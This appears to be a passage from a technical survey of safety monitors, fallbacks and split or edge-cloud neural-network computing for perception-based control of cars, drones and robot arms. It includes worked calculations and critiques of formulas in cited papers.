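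| Threshold ε | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 4% | 15% |
| Calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 57% | 2% |

They also simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm failed in 41 per cent of 1,000 runs without a monitor, in 30 per cent with a monitor that ignored uncertainty, and in 20 per cent with the full monitor. The full monitor left 8 per cent of runs unfinished, compared with 1 per cent for the monitor that ignored uncertainty. A version that also reacted to ordinary noise failed slightly less often, in 18 per cent of runs, but left 28 per cent unfinished.

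### How much time the fallback needs

An alarm is useful only if the fallback can still work. Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and its brakes slow it at a rate a. Let τ be the time from the moment the obstacle becomes detectable until the brakes take effect. The car travels vτ in that time and another v²/(2a) while braking, so it stops before the obstacle if

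vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d, or equivalently τ ≤ (d − v²/(2a))/v.

At 20 metres per second with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 400/12 = 33.3 metres, and every 0.1 seconds of delay adds 2 metres. If the obstacle becomes detectable at 50 metres, the monitor has 0.83 seconds. At 35 metres it has 0.08 seconds, less than the interval between two images at ten images per second. If the distance estimate may be too long by η, d − η replaces d in the formula, and an error of 2 metres shortens the available time by 0.1 seconds.

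The same reasoning applies to any fallback. A state is recoverable if the fallback keeps the system safe when it starts from that state. For the braking car, these are the states where d is at least v²/(2a). The system must detect the problem and prepare the fallback before the earliest time it could leave the recoverable states, and the fallback must then run to completion without relying on the faulty estimate.

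The delay includes the time it takes to receive the next image, run the monitor, plan the fallback and get a response from the brakes. Planning can take the longest. On the drone that Ganai and colleagues tested, checking for hazards took 0.011 seconds, but planning a path to a safe landing place took 1.28 seconds on average. A car at 20 metres per second would travel almost 26 metres in that time. Each query to the large language and vision models that the drone uses takes between 4 and 16 seconds, so the software makes these queries in advance and stores the answers. A stored landing place may become unsafe in the meantime, so the planner checks the route again.

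Slowing down early gives the monitor more time. At 10 metres per second, the braking distance falls to 8.3 metres, so if an obstacle is detectable at 50 metres, the monitor has 4.2 seconds instead of 0.83. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing car that uses this mild fallback. A network classifies the road ahead as straight or as one of six kinds of bend, and the car slows down when the classification is uncertain. An ordinary network classified 68 per cent of test images correctly and tended to be overconfident. A network that can assign belief to several classes together classified 76 per cent correctly, and its uncertainty rose clearly for images with fallen or randomly placed cones.

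### Predicting the chance of staying safe

A graded response like this works better with a probability than with a yes-or-no alarm. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents predictors that use only recent images and control inputs to estimate the probability that a system will be safe a given number of steps later. They were tested on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole on a cart, and Donkey Cars, which are small real cars that drive by camera. Some predictors compute the probability directly. Others first forecast what the camera will show and then estimate safety from that forecast, and these tended to work better for predictions further ahead.

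Mao and colleagues fitted a correction to held-out data, which reduced the calibration error (here, the average gap between the predicted and observed percentages of safe outcomes). The table shows a simple direct predictor's results at the longest horizon for each system.

| System | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 steps ahead | 13.9 points | 0.9 points |
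| Pole on a cart, 30 steps ahead | 73.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Donkey Car, 90 steps ahead | 28.0 points | 7.5 points |

The correction was least effective on the real car, where two other predictors still had errors of more than 20 points.

The researchers then grouped similar predictions and used conformal prediction to bound the remaining error in each group. They aimed for 95 per cent coverage and measured 96.2 per cent for the racing car, 96.1 for the pole and 98.5 for the Donkey Car. The average bounds were 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points respectively. For the racing car, a prediction of 85 per cent typically means between about 76 and 94 per cent.

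This interval describes the average of a group, so it can be correct even if some cases in the group are almost certain to end in a crash. The method also computes the bound by resampling one fixed dataset, so the guarantee covers further samples from that dataset but does not extend to data from a new road.

A well-calibrated predictor can still be poor at separating safe cases from unsafe ones. The most accurate predictor for the racing car classified 18 per cent of unsafe cases as safe at 60 steps and 36 per cent at 180. Mao and colleagues include false alarms in a combined accuracy score but do not report their rate separately.

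The component that checks racing-car images for unsafe cases missed 0.4 per cent of them on normal images but 53 per cent on 500 badly distorted forecasts. The miss rate on the distorted forecasts fell to 7 per cent when the network was adjusted during use to give confident and consistent answers for several altered copies of the same image. However, this adjustment changes the network after calibration, and it rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right.

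Calibration in Mao and colleagues' procedure fixes the interval width for each group, so a confident wrong prediction gets the same interval as a confident correct one. There is therefore little reason to share their expectation that unfamiliar drives will produce wider intervals, which would warn the controller.

They also acknowledge that the method works only if danger is visible, so it could not detect stress inside an aircraft's structure, and that it needs many labelled examples of unsafe behaviour. For the Donkey Car, people spent 5 to 10 hours labelling more than 10,000 images.

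### Checking the plan

Antonante, Veer and colleagues measured how much risk a perception failure adds to a car's planned path, but their calculation was too slow to use on the road. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a network called SPARQ to approximate it.

SPARQ's training examples came from scenes in recorded drives in Las Vegas, usually with one vehicle deleted. A planner chose paths for the incomplete scene, and a rule-based program scored them with the vehicle restored. SPARQ learned to use the incomplete scene, a path, and the missed vehicle's position and velocity to predict whether the path is safe, risky or critical. It checks about 256 paths in 0.024 seconds and takes another 0.006 seconds to propose a safer one. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 0.6 metres in the total of 0.03 seconds.

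Overall, SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1 per cent and a false-negative rate of 8.5 per cent. The table compares its results for critical paths with those of two worst-case methods, which reject any path that enters the area the missed vehicle could reach.

| Method | Critical paths missed | Share of critical alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 8% | 28% |
| Worst case, vehicle keeps its speed | 8% | 65% |
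| Worst case, vehicle may change speed | 1% | 70% |

The more cautious worst-case method missed far fewer critical paths, but it raised so many false alarms that stopping could be the car's only permitted option. In one scene with a kerb on the right and another vehicle on the left, SPARQ's proposed path left the road to pass the missed car, which broke a traffic rule but avoided a collision.

Filtering out false alarms also delays the response to real errors. If a monitor made 42 independent checks a second and 8.1 per cent of them gave false alarms, there would be more than three false alarms every second. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 45 seconds, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second would travel about a metre during the extra wait. In practice, false alarms are correlated, so requiring several in a row would reduce them by less than this.

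The study's greatest weakness is that SPARQ needs another monitor to find the missed vehicle and estimate its position and velocity. In the tests, SPARQ received the vehicle's recorded state, so the error rates do not account for mistakes in finding the vehicle and estimating its state, which is the hardest part of the task. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test SPARQ on a real car, and they leave other cities and driving styles to future work.

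### A monitor and fallback on a real robot

Cao and Bansal ran the most informative recent hardware test of a monitor with a fallback, in which a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of four monitors, they replayed 20 successful and 20 failed runs in each of three conditions: normal operation, a sudden jerk that threw the tomato out of the pan, and images delayed by ten steps (0.67 seconds). This made 480 runs in total.

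Their monitor compares the world model's prediction with the next observation and keeps a limit, q, on the expected difference. It then searches all predicted states within q for the one with the lowest safety value, and the fallback takes over if that value is too low. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts q during the run by changing the permitted miss rate:

α[k+1] = α[k] + λ(α − miss[k]),

where miss[k] is 1 if the difference exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. With the target α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α[k] by 0.04, which makes the next limit larger. Each hit raises it by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, so the miss rate settles near 20 per cent even if conditions change.

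All four monitors prevented many failures in normal operation. With delayed images, the new monitor rescued twice as many failed runs as the best of the others. Seo and colleagues' monitor did well when the tomato was jerked out but responded too weakly to the delayed images, probably because those images still looked familiar. Cao and Bansal used the successful runs to check for harmful false alarms, and report that their monitor preserved task completion.

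But replays follow a fixed sequence of actions, so they may not show the drawbacks of repeated interventions. In a simulation where the arm reacted freely, Seo and colleagues' monitor had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it often treated unfamiliar states as unsafe until the arm stalled. The new monitor also left more tasks unfinished in this simulation, partly because the controller had never learned to resume after an intervention.

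The new monitor took 39.6 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics processor, about twice as long as the others. This fits within the 66.7 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

The statistical guarantee is weak. After 170 steps, or 11 seconds, the adaptive rule alone ensures a miss rate of at most 30 per cent, however conditions change. But the monitor also caps q, using 30 calibration runs, to keep the search realistic. With the cap, the theorem guarantees only that the miss rate stays below 55 per cent in at least three quarters of runs. This weaker guarantee requires exchangeability, which the fallback's actions can break. Under either bound, the misses could still cluster when the danger is greatest, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

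### A learned monitor for a learned network

These monitors are also neural networks, so they can fail for the same reasons as the perception network. Calibration partly addresses this problem. In an indoor robot simulator, *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) tested a network that predicts whether the robot can still recover. The robot reached the required safety rate when the network's predictions were calibrated, but sometimes missed it when the same network was used in simpler ways.

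The guarantee from calibration depends on the examples used. Seo and colleagues calibrate ε only on familiar runs, because nobody has a representative sample of situations the robot has never encountered. Their guarantee therefore limits false alarms in familiar conditions but not missed failures in unfamiliar ones. Limiting missed failures requires examples of failure. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a threshold calibrated on such examples keeps the probability of accepting a failure below a chosen level, provided that the examples and new cases are exchangeable. A monitor could meet that level by refusing nearly every action, so the paper compares how often different designs refuse actions at the same level.

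Adjusting a monitor's threshold cannot restore information that the network has discarded. If the compressed image no longer shows whether a cup is full, a monitor that reads only that image cannot warn of a spill. A monitor can also become much less useful in new conditions, at the same time as the perception network gets worse. Undetected dangerous cases are about 240 times rarer with a monitor that misses 0.4 per cent of them than with no monitor, but a monitor that misses 53 per cent reduces them by less than half.

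A monitor is more useful if it draws on evidence that the perception network did not produce, such as a radar measurement or the difference between predicted and observed movement. Engineers can also state the conditions in which they tested the monitor. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) limit the assurance for their robot-arm monitor to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their expected placement, in light that keeps them visible. They call this assurance empirical because it depends on how accurately the monitor learned from about 500 simulated runs per task.

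## Split computing: accuracy, delay and early exits

A remote server can run a larger and usually more accurate perception network than a car can, but using it lengthens the delay between sensor and actuator. Engineers therefore have to weigh the accuracy of an estimate against its age.

In their 2024 position paper, Capogrosso and colleagues compare four arrangements:

- The whole network runs on the device. No data have to travel, but the network must be small. Engineers can shrink a network by pruning it, by storing its numbers with fewer digits or by training a small network to imitate a large one, all of which may reduce accuracy.
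- The whole network runs on a server, and every image has to cross the wireless link.
- The network is split between the device, which runs the head (the first layers), and a server, which runs the tail (the rest).
- The network is split and has an early exit, a small output layer at the end of the head. If its answer seems reliable, the device uses it and sends nothing.

### One image on its way to the server

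Danek, Becvar and Janes (2025), in *Real-World Modeling of Computation Offloading for Neural Networks with Early Exits*, timed each stage on an autonomous vehicle's computer with a 5G link. Their network recognises 43 kinds of road sign. It is based on the image classifier VGG16 and has five blocks of layers.

If the split comes after the second block, the vehicle runs the first two blocks, and a small network called an encoder compresses their output to an eighth of its size. The vehicle sends the compressed data to a server near the base station. A decoder there reconstructs an approximation of the original output, the remaining three blocks process it, and the server sends back the type of sign.

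The researchers fitted formulas to their measurements, which give the following delays. The server's own computation takes less than 9 milliseconds in every case.

| Split point | Data sent | Time on the vehicle | Time on the link | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 (all on the server) | 1,750 kilobits | 36 ms | 172 ms | 216 ms |
| After block 1 | 1,206 kilobits | 112 ms | 128 ms | 247 ms |
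| After block 2 | 625 kilobits | 203 ms | 81 ms | 289 ms |
| After block 3 | 279 kilobits | 345 ms | 53 ms | 401 ms |
| After block 4 | 101 kilobits | 474 ms | 38 ms | 514 ms |
| None (all on the vehicle) | 0 | 528 ms | 0 | 528 ms |

On this vehicle, sending the whole image is fastest. Running a block on board shortens the transmission, but by less time than the slow onboard processor takes to run the block. Even sending the whole image takes 216 milliseconds, which is slow for driving because a car at 20 metres per second travels 4.3 metres in that time.

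In this example, the same formulas show that splitting is fastest only for a middle range of onboard speeds. If the onboard processor ran the blocks three times as fast, splitting after block 2 would take 163 milliseconds, compared with 176 for the vehicle alone and 216 for the server alone. If it ran them ten times as fast, the vehicle alone would need only 53 milliseconds, and no split could be faster.

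### Choosing the split point

A good split point leaves little data to send and loses little of the information that the tail needs. The simplest method is to look for layers whose output is smaller than their input. In VGG16 these are the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values. Capogrosso and colleagues consider three of them, which they number 5, 9 and 13.

Another method measures how important each layer's neurons are to the answer. A neuron's saliency is the gradient of the correct decision with respect to that neuron, which shows how much a small change in its output would affect the decision. Adding up the saliency of the neurons in each layer gives a curve over the layers, and engineers can insert an encoder and decoder at its peaks with little loss of accuracy. For VGG16, the curve also peaks at layers 11 and 15, which a search by size alone would miss because they are the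 same size as neighbouring layers.

Capogrosso and colleagues tested these two split points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and ships. For a 32 × 32 image, layer 11 of VGG16 outputs 8,192 numbers and layer 15 outputs 2,048. Their encoder halves these outputs, so the device sends 4,096 or 1,024 numbers. The original image has only 3,072, so splitting at layer 11 moves some computation to the device but sends more numbers over the link than the image contains.

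### Late data or damaged data

Wireless links lose packets, the small units in which data travel. The common protocol TCP resends lost packets, so the data arrive complete but may be late. The protocol UDP does not resend them, so the data arrive promptly but with gaps that can make the tail's output wrong.

Larger transmissions are more likely to lose at least one packet. If each number takes four bytes and a packet carries 1,460 bytes, the output of layer 11 needs 12 packets and that of layer 15 needs three. When the link loses 3 per cent of packets at random, 31 per cent of images are missing at least one packet with the split at layer 11, compared with 9 per cent at layer 15.

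Capogrosso and colleagues simulated splits at layers 11 and 15 with a time limit of 0.05 seconds per image. With TCP, the split at layer 15 met the limit at every loss rate they tested, up to 5 per cent, but the split at layer 11 missed it once the loss rate exceeded 3 per cent. As the loss rate rose, the delay grew under TCP with no change in accuracy, while under UDP the accuracy fell and the delay stayed constant.

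To find out which is worse for safety, they computed the maximum diameter of the reachable sets for two systems, a simplified one-tenth-scale racing car and a cruise control. They compared both splits with both protocols at loss rates from 1 to 5 per cent.

For the racing car, splitting at layer 11 with TCP became the worst of the four configurations at loss rates of 4 per cent and above, because resending packets added more than 20 milliseconds. For the cruise control, the same configuration gave smaller reachable sets than either UDP configuration at every loss rate. The racing car is more sensitive to timing, so no configuration is best for every system. But the differences were small, as all the reachable sets had diameters of about 2.2 to 2.3 metres for the racing car and about 5.8 to 6.5 metres for the cruise control.

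These figures also depend on a doubtful conversion from classification accuracy to state estimation error. VGG16 classifies photographs and does not estimate a state, so the researchers assumed that a network with accuracy a has an error of (1 − a)². An accuracy of 90 per cent becomes an error of 0.01, and 70 per cent becomes 0.09. But accuracy measures only how often a network is wrong, and control also depends on how large the errors are. For example, two networks may both estimate the gap to within a metre in 90 per cent of images, while one is off by 2 metres in the rest and the other by 20.

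The calculation also uses the latency as the sampling period, as if the car took a new image only after receiving the previous result. A real car could take images more often and receive each result late, which affects the closed loop differently. The study shows that the most accurate split need not be the safest, but its diameters cannot be used as safety margins.

### Deciding when to exit early

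An early exit avoids the link for some images. Its accuracy depends on its position. In the road-sign network, the exit after the first block was right for 32 per cent of images, the exit after the third block for more than 80 per cent, and the final output for 93 per cent.

The device therefore needs a test for each image, which usually compares the exit's confidence, the probability it gives to its most likely class, with a threshold. Suppose an exit computes raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three classes. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. If the threshold is 80 per cent, the device accepts the first class and stops.

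If the network is overconfident, too many images pass this test. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Engineers choose T on held-out images so that the probabilities match the observed results as closely as possible. With T = 2, the top probability in the example falls from 87 to 67 per cent, and the device sends the image on.

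In *Calibration-Aided Edge Inference Offloading via Adaptive Model Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Pacheco, Couto and Simeone measured the effect of calibration on CIFAR-10 with an exit near the start of a network. They divided the test images into batches of 512 and counted the batches in which the accuracy of the early answers fell below the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 87.5 per cent, this happened in about 40 per cent of batches without calibration. With calibration, it did not happen at any threshold below 87.5 per cent.

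Calibration also means that more images go to the server, which takes time. When the required accuracy was only 75 per cent, the uncalibrated network sometimes did better, because it was accurate enough and met more deadlines. When the requirement was 85 per cent, the uncalibrated network missed the accuracy requirement, the deadline or both in at least 70 per cent of batches, however long the deadline. The calibrated network's failure rate fell to 10 per cent when the deadline was long enough.

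Even a calibrated confidence does not indicate whether the server would do better. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) point to images that no part of the network can classify correctly. A calibrated exit has low confidence in these images, so they pass through every layer without any benefit. The researchers train the exit's score to take the later layers into account, which improved accuracy for the same amount of computation. This score is useful for deciding when to stop, but it can be high for a wrong answer if more computation would not help, so a controller needs a separate measure of how wrong the answer may be.

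### Errors among the early answers

Split conformal prediction can provide such a measure, but the exit test can undermine its guarantee. Suppose the exit's prediction sets have 90 per cent coverage over all images, and 60 per cent of images exit early. Out of 1,000 images, about 100 sets miss the true answer. If all 100 come from the 600 images that exit early, 16.7 per cent of the early sets miss the true answer. If only 20 per cent of images exit early, up to half of the early sets could miss it. A good exit test sends most of these misses to the server, but if the network is overconfident, they may exit early instead.

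Several exits make the problem worse. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) gives an example in which each exit has 90 per cent coverage but fails on a different tenth of the inputs. An exit returns a single wrong answer when it fails and a larger set containing the right answer otherwise. A program that stops at the first single-answer set therefore picks a failing exit whenever there is one, so with four exits it is wrong on 40 per cent of inputs. In tests on eight combinations of language task and network, calibrating each exit separately gave 81.4 per cent coverage instead of 90.

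Their remedy records each possible answer's worst score so far and rejects the answer once that score exceeds a threshold. The prediction set can therefore only shrink from one exit to the next, so if the threshold gives the final set 90 per cent coverage, stopping earlier cannot reduce that coverage. In the tests, coverage was 90.1 per cent and the computation took 71 per cent of the full time. An existing method did equally well on these tasks, but the new one had an advantage with many exits and little calibration data. The new method's guarantee is still an average over all inputs, so in the example above, up to 16.7 per cent of the sets returned early could omit the correct answer.

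Two other methods address the early answers themselves. *SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) sets each exit's threshold to limit the error rate among the images that exit accepts. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, with a target of 5 per cent, the observed error rate was 4.8 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for a common rule based on how evenly the probabilities are spread. These measurements are more convincing than the proof. The theorem is about wrong classifications, but Khazem writes in the discussion that the guarantee concerns a shortfall in confidence. The method also calibrates every exit on all images, although later exits receive only those that earlier exits declined.

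*Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies a system with a small model on the device and a large one on a server. The small model produces a set of possible answers, which is acceptable if the large model gives those answers a total probability of at least, say, 90 per cent. The method uses reference data to choose which inputs the device may handle, and it limits the average share of unacceptable sets among them. This guarantee treats the large model's probabilities as correct, so it does not count mistakes that both models make. It also applies to a batch of inputs, whereas a controller has to act on each image as it arrives.

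All these methods, like most work on early exits, concern classes or other discrete answers, but a controller needs numerical estimates with error bounds. For a single exit, ordinary split conformal prediction can provide these bounds if engineers calibrate only on images that pass the exit test. For example, if 600 of 1,000 calibration images pass, setting the bound from the 541st smallest of their scores gives 90 per cent coverage for distance estimates made at that exit. This requires exchangeable images and an exit rule that does not change after calibration. If the car also exits early whenever the link is congested, it will use early estimates for images that fail the test, and the coverage guarantee does not apply to them.

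### Robots that share a model with a server

The same choice arises with large robot models. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. According to *RoboECC* (2026), such models produce only 3 to 5 outputs per second without optimisation, while real-time control needs more than 30.

The survey *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose whole model runs on a server. At ten control cycles per second, each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds and handling the images takes at least 1.5 to 3, which leaves about 17 to 28 milliseconds for the trip to the server and back.

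Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a model split between a large backbone in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot's own computer. Google DeepMind reduced the backbone's response time from seconds to less than 160 milliseconds. The total delay from camera image to movement commands is about 250 milliseconds.

The robot nevertheless carries out 50 commands per second, because each output contains a series of them. This makes the movement smooth, but the commands do not reflect new images at that rate. If a new series arrives every 250 milliseconds, the robot carries out the last command of each series when the image used to compute it is almost half a second old. In tests on real robots, the model succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on half of 20 varied tasks. The model outputs movements, not a state estimate, so a designer cannot simply add an error bound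 η to its output.

Google DeepMind has also developed models that do not need a server. It announced the first in June 2025, for uses where delay matters or the connection is unreliable. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the successor to that model, On-Device 2, in July 2026, alongside a more capable model for the same kind of control.

A newer split design keeps a current view of the scene on the robot. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) run a model with 7 billion parameters on a server and a small image network on the robot. The robot never waits for the server and instead combines the latest server output, however old, with its own current image. During training, the large model receives both current and older images,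 but the target is always the correct movement for the present moment. This favours server outputs that stay useful for a while, such as which object to pick up, and leaves precise positions to the onboard network.

In simulated tasks without delay, the design succeeded in 92 to 98 per cent of trials, depending on the type of task. With random delays of up to 40 time steps, twice the longest delay used in training, it succeeded in 64 to 78 per cent. An earlier method that predicts the robot's state at the time of action succeeded in at most 6 per cent.

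The researchers also tested both methods on a real robot arm, running ten trials per setting. With an extra second of delay, the new design succeeded in eight trials with stationary objects and seven with moving ones, while the earlier method failed every time. The new design has a clear advantage, but ten trials give only a rough estimate of its success rate. For seven successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent.

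## Controllers that combine onboard and remote estimates

A car can use both a fast onboard estimate and a slower, more accurate one from a remote server. When its camera shows a pedestrian, a small onboard network can give a rough distance within milliseconds, and the controller can start braking. When the server's more accurate distance arrives, the controller corrects the braking. *Controllers for Edge-Cloud Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of such a controller and tests it in simulation.

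The design sends every measurement to two separate networks, a small one in the car and a large one on a server. The same equations apply to a split network whose early exit gives the rough estimate and whose tail gives the accurate one.

### Three inputs in one period

The car takes a measurement at the start of each sampling period of h seconds. The onboard estimate leads to a control input u_E after a delay d_E, and the remote estimate leads to a control input u_C after a longer delay d_C. (E and C stand for "edge" and "cloud".) If both delays are shorter than h, period k has three stages:

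1. From 0 to d_E, the car still carries out the remote input from the previous period, u_C[k−1].
2. From d_E to d_C, it carries out the new onboard input, u_E[k].
3. From d_C to h, it carries out the new remote input, u_C[k].

In the main simulation, h is 20 milliseconds, d_E is 5 and d_C is 15. The onboard input therefore acts for half of each period. The remote input acts for the last 5 milliseconds of each period and the first 5 milliseconds of the next.

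The equation x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bu[k] assumes one constant input for the whole period. With three inputs, its last term splits into three:

x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Γ_old·u_C[k−1] + Γ_E·u_E[k] + Γ_C·u_C[k].

Each matrix Γ gives the effect that one input has on the state by the end of the period.

### Deriving the three effects

These matrices follow from the equation of motion in continuous time, dx/dt = A_c·x + B_c·u. Its standard solution over one period is

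x(h) = e^(A_c·h)·x(0) + ∫₀ʰ e^(A_c·(h−t))·B_c·u(t) dt.

The factor e^(A_c·(h−t)) describes how an input applied at time t affects the state in the time that remains, h − t. Let s be this remaining time. An input that is constant from t₁ to t₂ then has the effect

Γ = ∫ e^(A_c·s) ds · B_c, with s running from h − t₂ to h − t₁.

The table compares the limits given by this formula with those Zhu and colleagues publish. The numbers in brackets are in milliseconds, for the delays used in the simulation.

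| Input | When it acts | Limits from the standard solution | Printed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old remote, u_C[k−1] | 0 to d_E | h − d_E to h (15 to 20) | h − d_C to h − d_C + d_E (5 to 10) |
| New onboard, u_E[k] | d_E to d_C | h − d_C to h − d_E (5 to 15) | 0 to d_C − d_E (0 to 10) |
| New remote, u_C[k] | d_C to h | 0 to h − d_C (0 to 5) | 0 to h − d_C (0 to 5) |

The printed intervals for the first two inputs have the right length but the wrong position. The intervals should cover the 20 milliseconds exactly once, but as printed they cover the range from 0 to 10 twice and omit 10 to 20, as if the first two inputs acted later in the period than they do.

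Timing matters because an early input has longer to take effect. Xu and colleagues describe an F1Tenth racing car with a linear model whose states are the car's sideways position and heading. At the model's speed of 6.5 metres per second, turning the steering by 0.1 radians for a whole period moves the car 2.6 millimetres sideways. If all three inputs equal 0.1, their effects should add up to the same distance, but with the printed limits they add up to 1.3 millimetres, exactly half that. The change in heading is correct because it depends only on how long each input acts.

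Xu and colleagues state the model again with a different upper limit for the old remote input, h − d_E + d_C. With that limit, the input's interval runs from 5 to 30 milliseconds, longer than the period. Their formulas for a single network are correct.

These may be printing errors, but if the simulation used the same limits, they could have biased its main comparison. When d_E equals d_C, the onboard stage disappears and the printed limits become correct. The mistake would therefore have affected the combined controllers but not the onboard-only or remote-only ones.

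### The augmented state and the gains

With perfect perception and a single input per period, x[k] is enough to choose the next input. Here the next state also depends on u_C[k−1], which the car is still carrying out when the period begins. Zhu and colleagues therefore add that input to the state:

z[k] = (x[k], u_C[k−1]).

For the F1Tenth model, z contains three numbers: position, heading and the last remote steering command. If v[k] = (u_E[k], u_C[k]) contains both new inputs, the system again has the usual form,

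z[k+1] = Φz[k] + Γv[k],

where

- Φ has the rows (A, Γ_old) and (0, 0),
- Γ has the rows (Γ_E, Γ_C) and (0, I).

The upper rows repeat the equation of motion. The lower rows store the new remote input for the next period. I is the identity matrix, which leaves that input unchanged.

The researchers compute the gains with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method for linear systems. It minimises the total cost

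J = Σₖ (z[k]ᵀQz[k] + v[k]ᵀRv[k]).

The matrix Q sets the cost of deviations from the target, and R sets the cost of strong inputs. The solution uses a matrix P, defined so that zᵀPz is the lowest possible future cost from the state z. P satisfies the Riccati equation,

P = ΦᵀPΦ − ΦᵀPΓ(ΓᵀPΓ + R)⁻¹ΓᵀPΦ + Q,

and the best inputs are v = −Kz with

K = (ΓᵀPΓ + R)⁻¹ΓᵀPΦ.

In the lane-keeping example from the earlier sections, the car's offset follows x[k+1] = x[k] + u[k], so Φ and Γ are both 1. With Q = R = 1, the Riccati equation becomes P² = P + 1. This gives P = 1.62 and K = 0.62, close to the gain of 0.6 used before. Raising R to 10 penalizes corrections more heavily and lowers K to 0.27.

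Zhu and colleagues print v = Kz without the minus sign. With the formula as printed, the lane-keeping car would steer away from the centre, and its offset would grow by 62 per cent at every step.

For the combined controller, K has separate rows for the onboard and remote inputs. The method chooses both rows together, taking into account how long each input will act. However, it treats both estimates as exact, so it does not reduce the onboard gain to allow for the onboard network's larger errors.

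### The F1Tenth simulation

The researchers simulated an F1Tenth car with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, for ten periods, or 0.2 seconds. The random errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 for the onboard network and 0.2 for the remote one. For each arrangement, they sampled 10,000 trajectories and recorded the largest values of x₁, x₂ and the control input.

| Arrangement | Largest x₁ | Largest x₂ | Largest control input |
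|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard only | 51.10 | 229.94 | 326.03 |
| Remote only | 28.05 | 106.28 | 54.99 |
| Combined | 22.65 | 89.06 | 141.27 |
| Combined, changed delays | 20.33 | 73.65 | 31.05 |
| Ideal (no delay, no error) | 19.15 | 58.96 | 27.19 |

Combining the two networks reduced the largest x₁ by 19 per cent and the largest x₂ by 16 per cent compared with using the remote network alone, but the largest control input was 2.6 times as high. Zhu and colleagues note that strong inputs may require a larger battery in an electric vehicle. An input that large might also exceed what the motor or the steering can deliver, and the linear model does not include those limits.

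The input fell below the remote-only level when the researchers made the onboard network slower and the remote one faster while keeping their errors the same. The remote delay fell from 15 to 9 milliseconds. The paper does not give the new onboard delay, but it was longer than the original 5 milliseconds, so the onboard input acted for less than 4 milliseconds per period instead of 10. The less accurate onboard estimate therefore had less influence, which probably explains much of the improvement.

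The fourth row of the table is therefore weak evidence for combining the networks. The remote network alone would also have done better with a delay of 9 milliseconds, but the researchers did not test this. The second and third rows allow a fair comparison because their delays are the same. In that comparison, combining the networks gave a smaller reachable set but used a stronger input.

The absolute values are hard to interpret, partly because the paper gives no units for them. In the paper's description, every trajectory also starts at (0, 0) and the only target is zero. A controller of the form v = −Kz would then always output zero, and the car would stay at (0, 0) whatever the random errors. The simulation must have used a different starting state or a target that the paper leaves out.

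The study also does not determine how large each network should be. Zhu and colleagues propose choosing the sizes to minimise the reachable set, but they changed only the delays in the simulation. A larger onboard network would normally be more accurate but slower, so in a real design accuracy and delay would change together.

### Random factors in place of networks

In this simulation, the researchers imitated perception errors without a neural network by multiplying the entries of K that act on the state by random factors. This is equivalent to multiplying each state variable by a factor λ to get its estimate, so that x̂ = λx.

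They state that these factors come from normal distributions with mean zero, and also that both networks are right on average. The two statements conflict. If λ had mean zero, the average estimate would be zero wherever the car was, and the controller would on average not react at all. An estimate that is right on average requires a factor with mean one:

x̂ = (1 + δ)x, where δ has mean zero.

This is probably what the researchers meant. Xu and colleagues write the estimate in this form elsewhere, when they calculate how sensitive a system is to errors in each variable. If so, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the network would estimate a 1-metre offset as between 0.7 and 1.3 metres about two thirds of the time.

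Even in this form, the model makes the controller's task easier than it would be with real networks. The error shrinks with the state, so an estimate of zero offset is always exact. A real lane-detection network can be wrong by 10 centimetres even when the car is in the middle of the lane, which keeps the car from settling there. The simulated errors are also random draws, so they partly cancel, whereas a real network's errors can persist from one image to the next. The model also omits mistakes that both networks share, which are especially likely in a split network, where both estimates depend on the same head.

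Random errors of this kind also mean that the reachable sets are samples, unlike the worst-case sets described earlier. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so simulating more trajectories would eventually produce larger values. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives a new trajectory from the same simulation a 1 in 10,001 chance of exceeding the largest x₁ found so far. An hour of driving contains 18,000 stretches of 0.2 seconds, so if each had the same chance, the car would exceed that value about twice an hour.

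### Remote answers that take several periods

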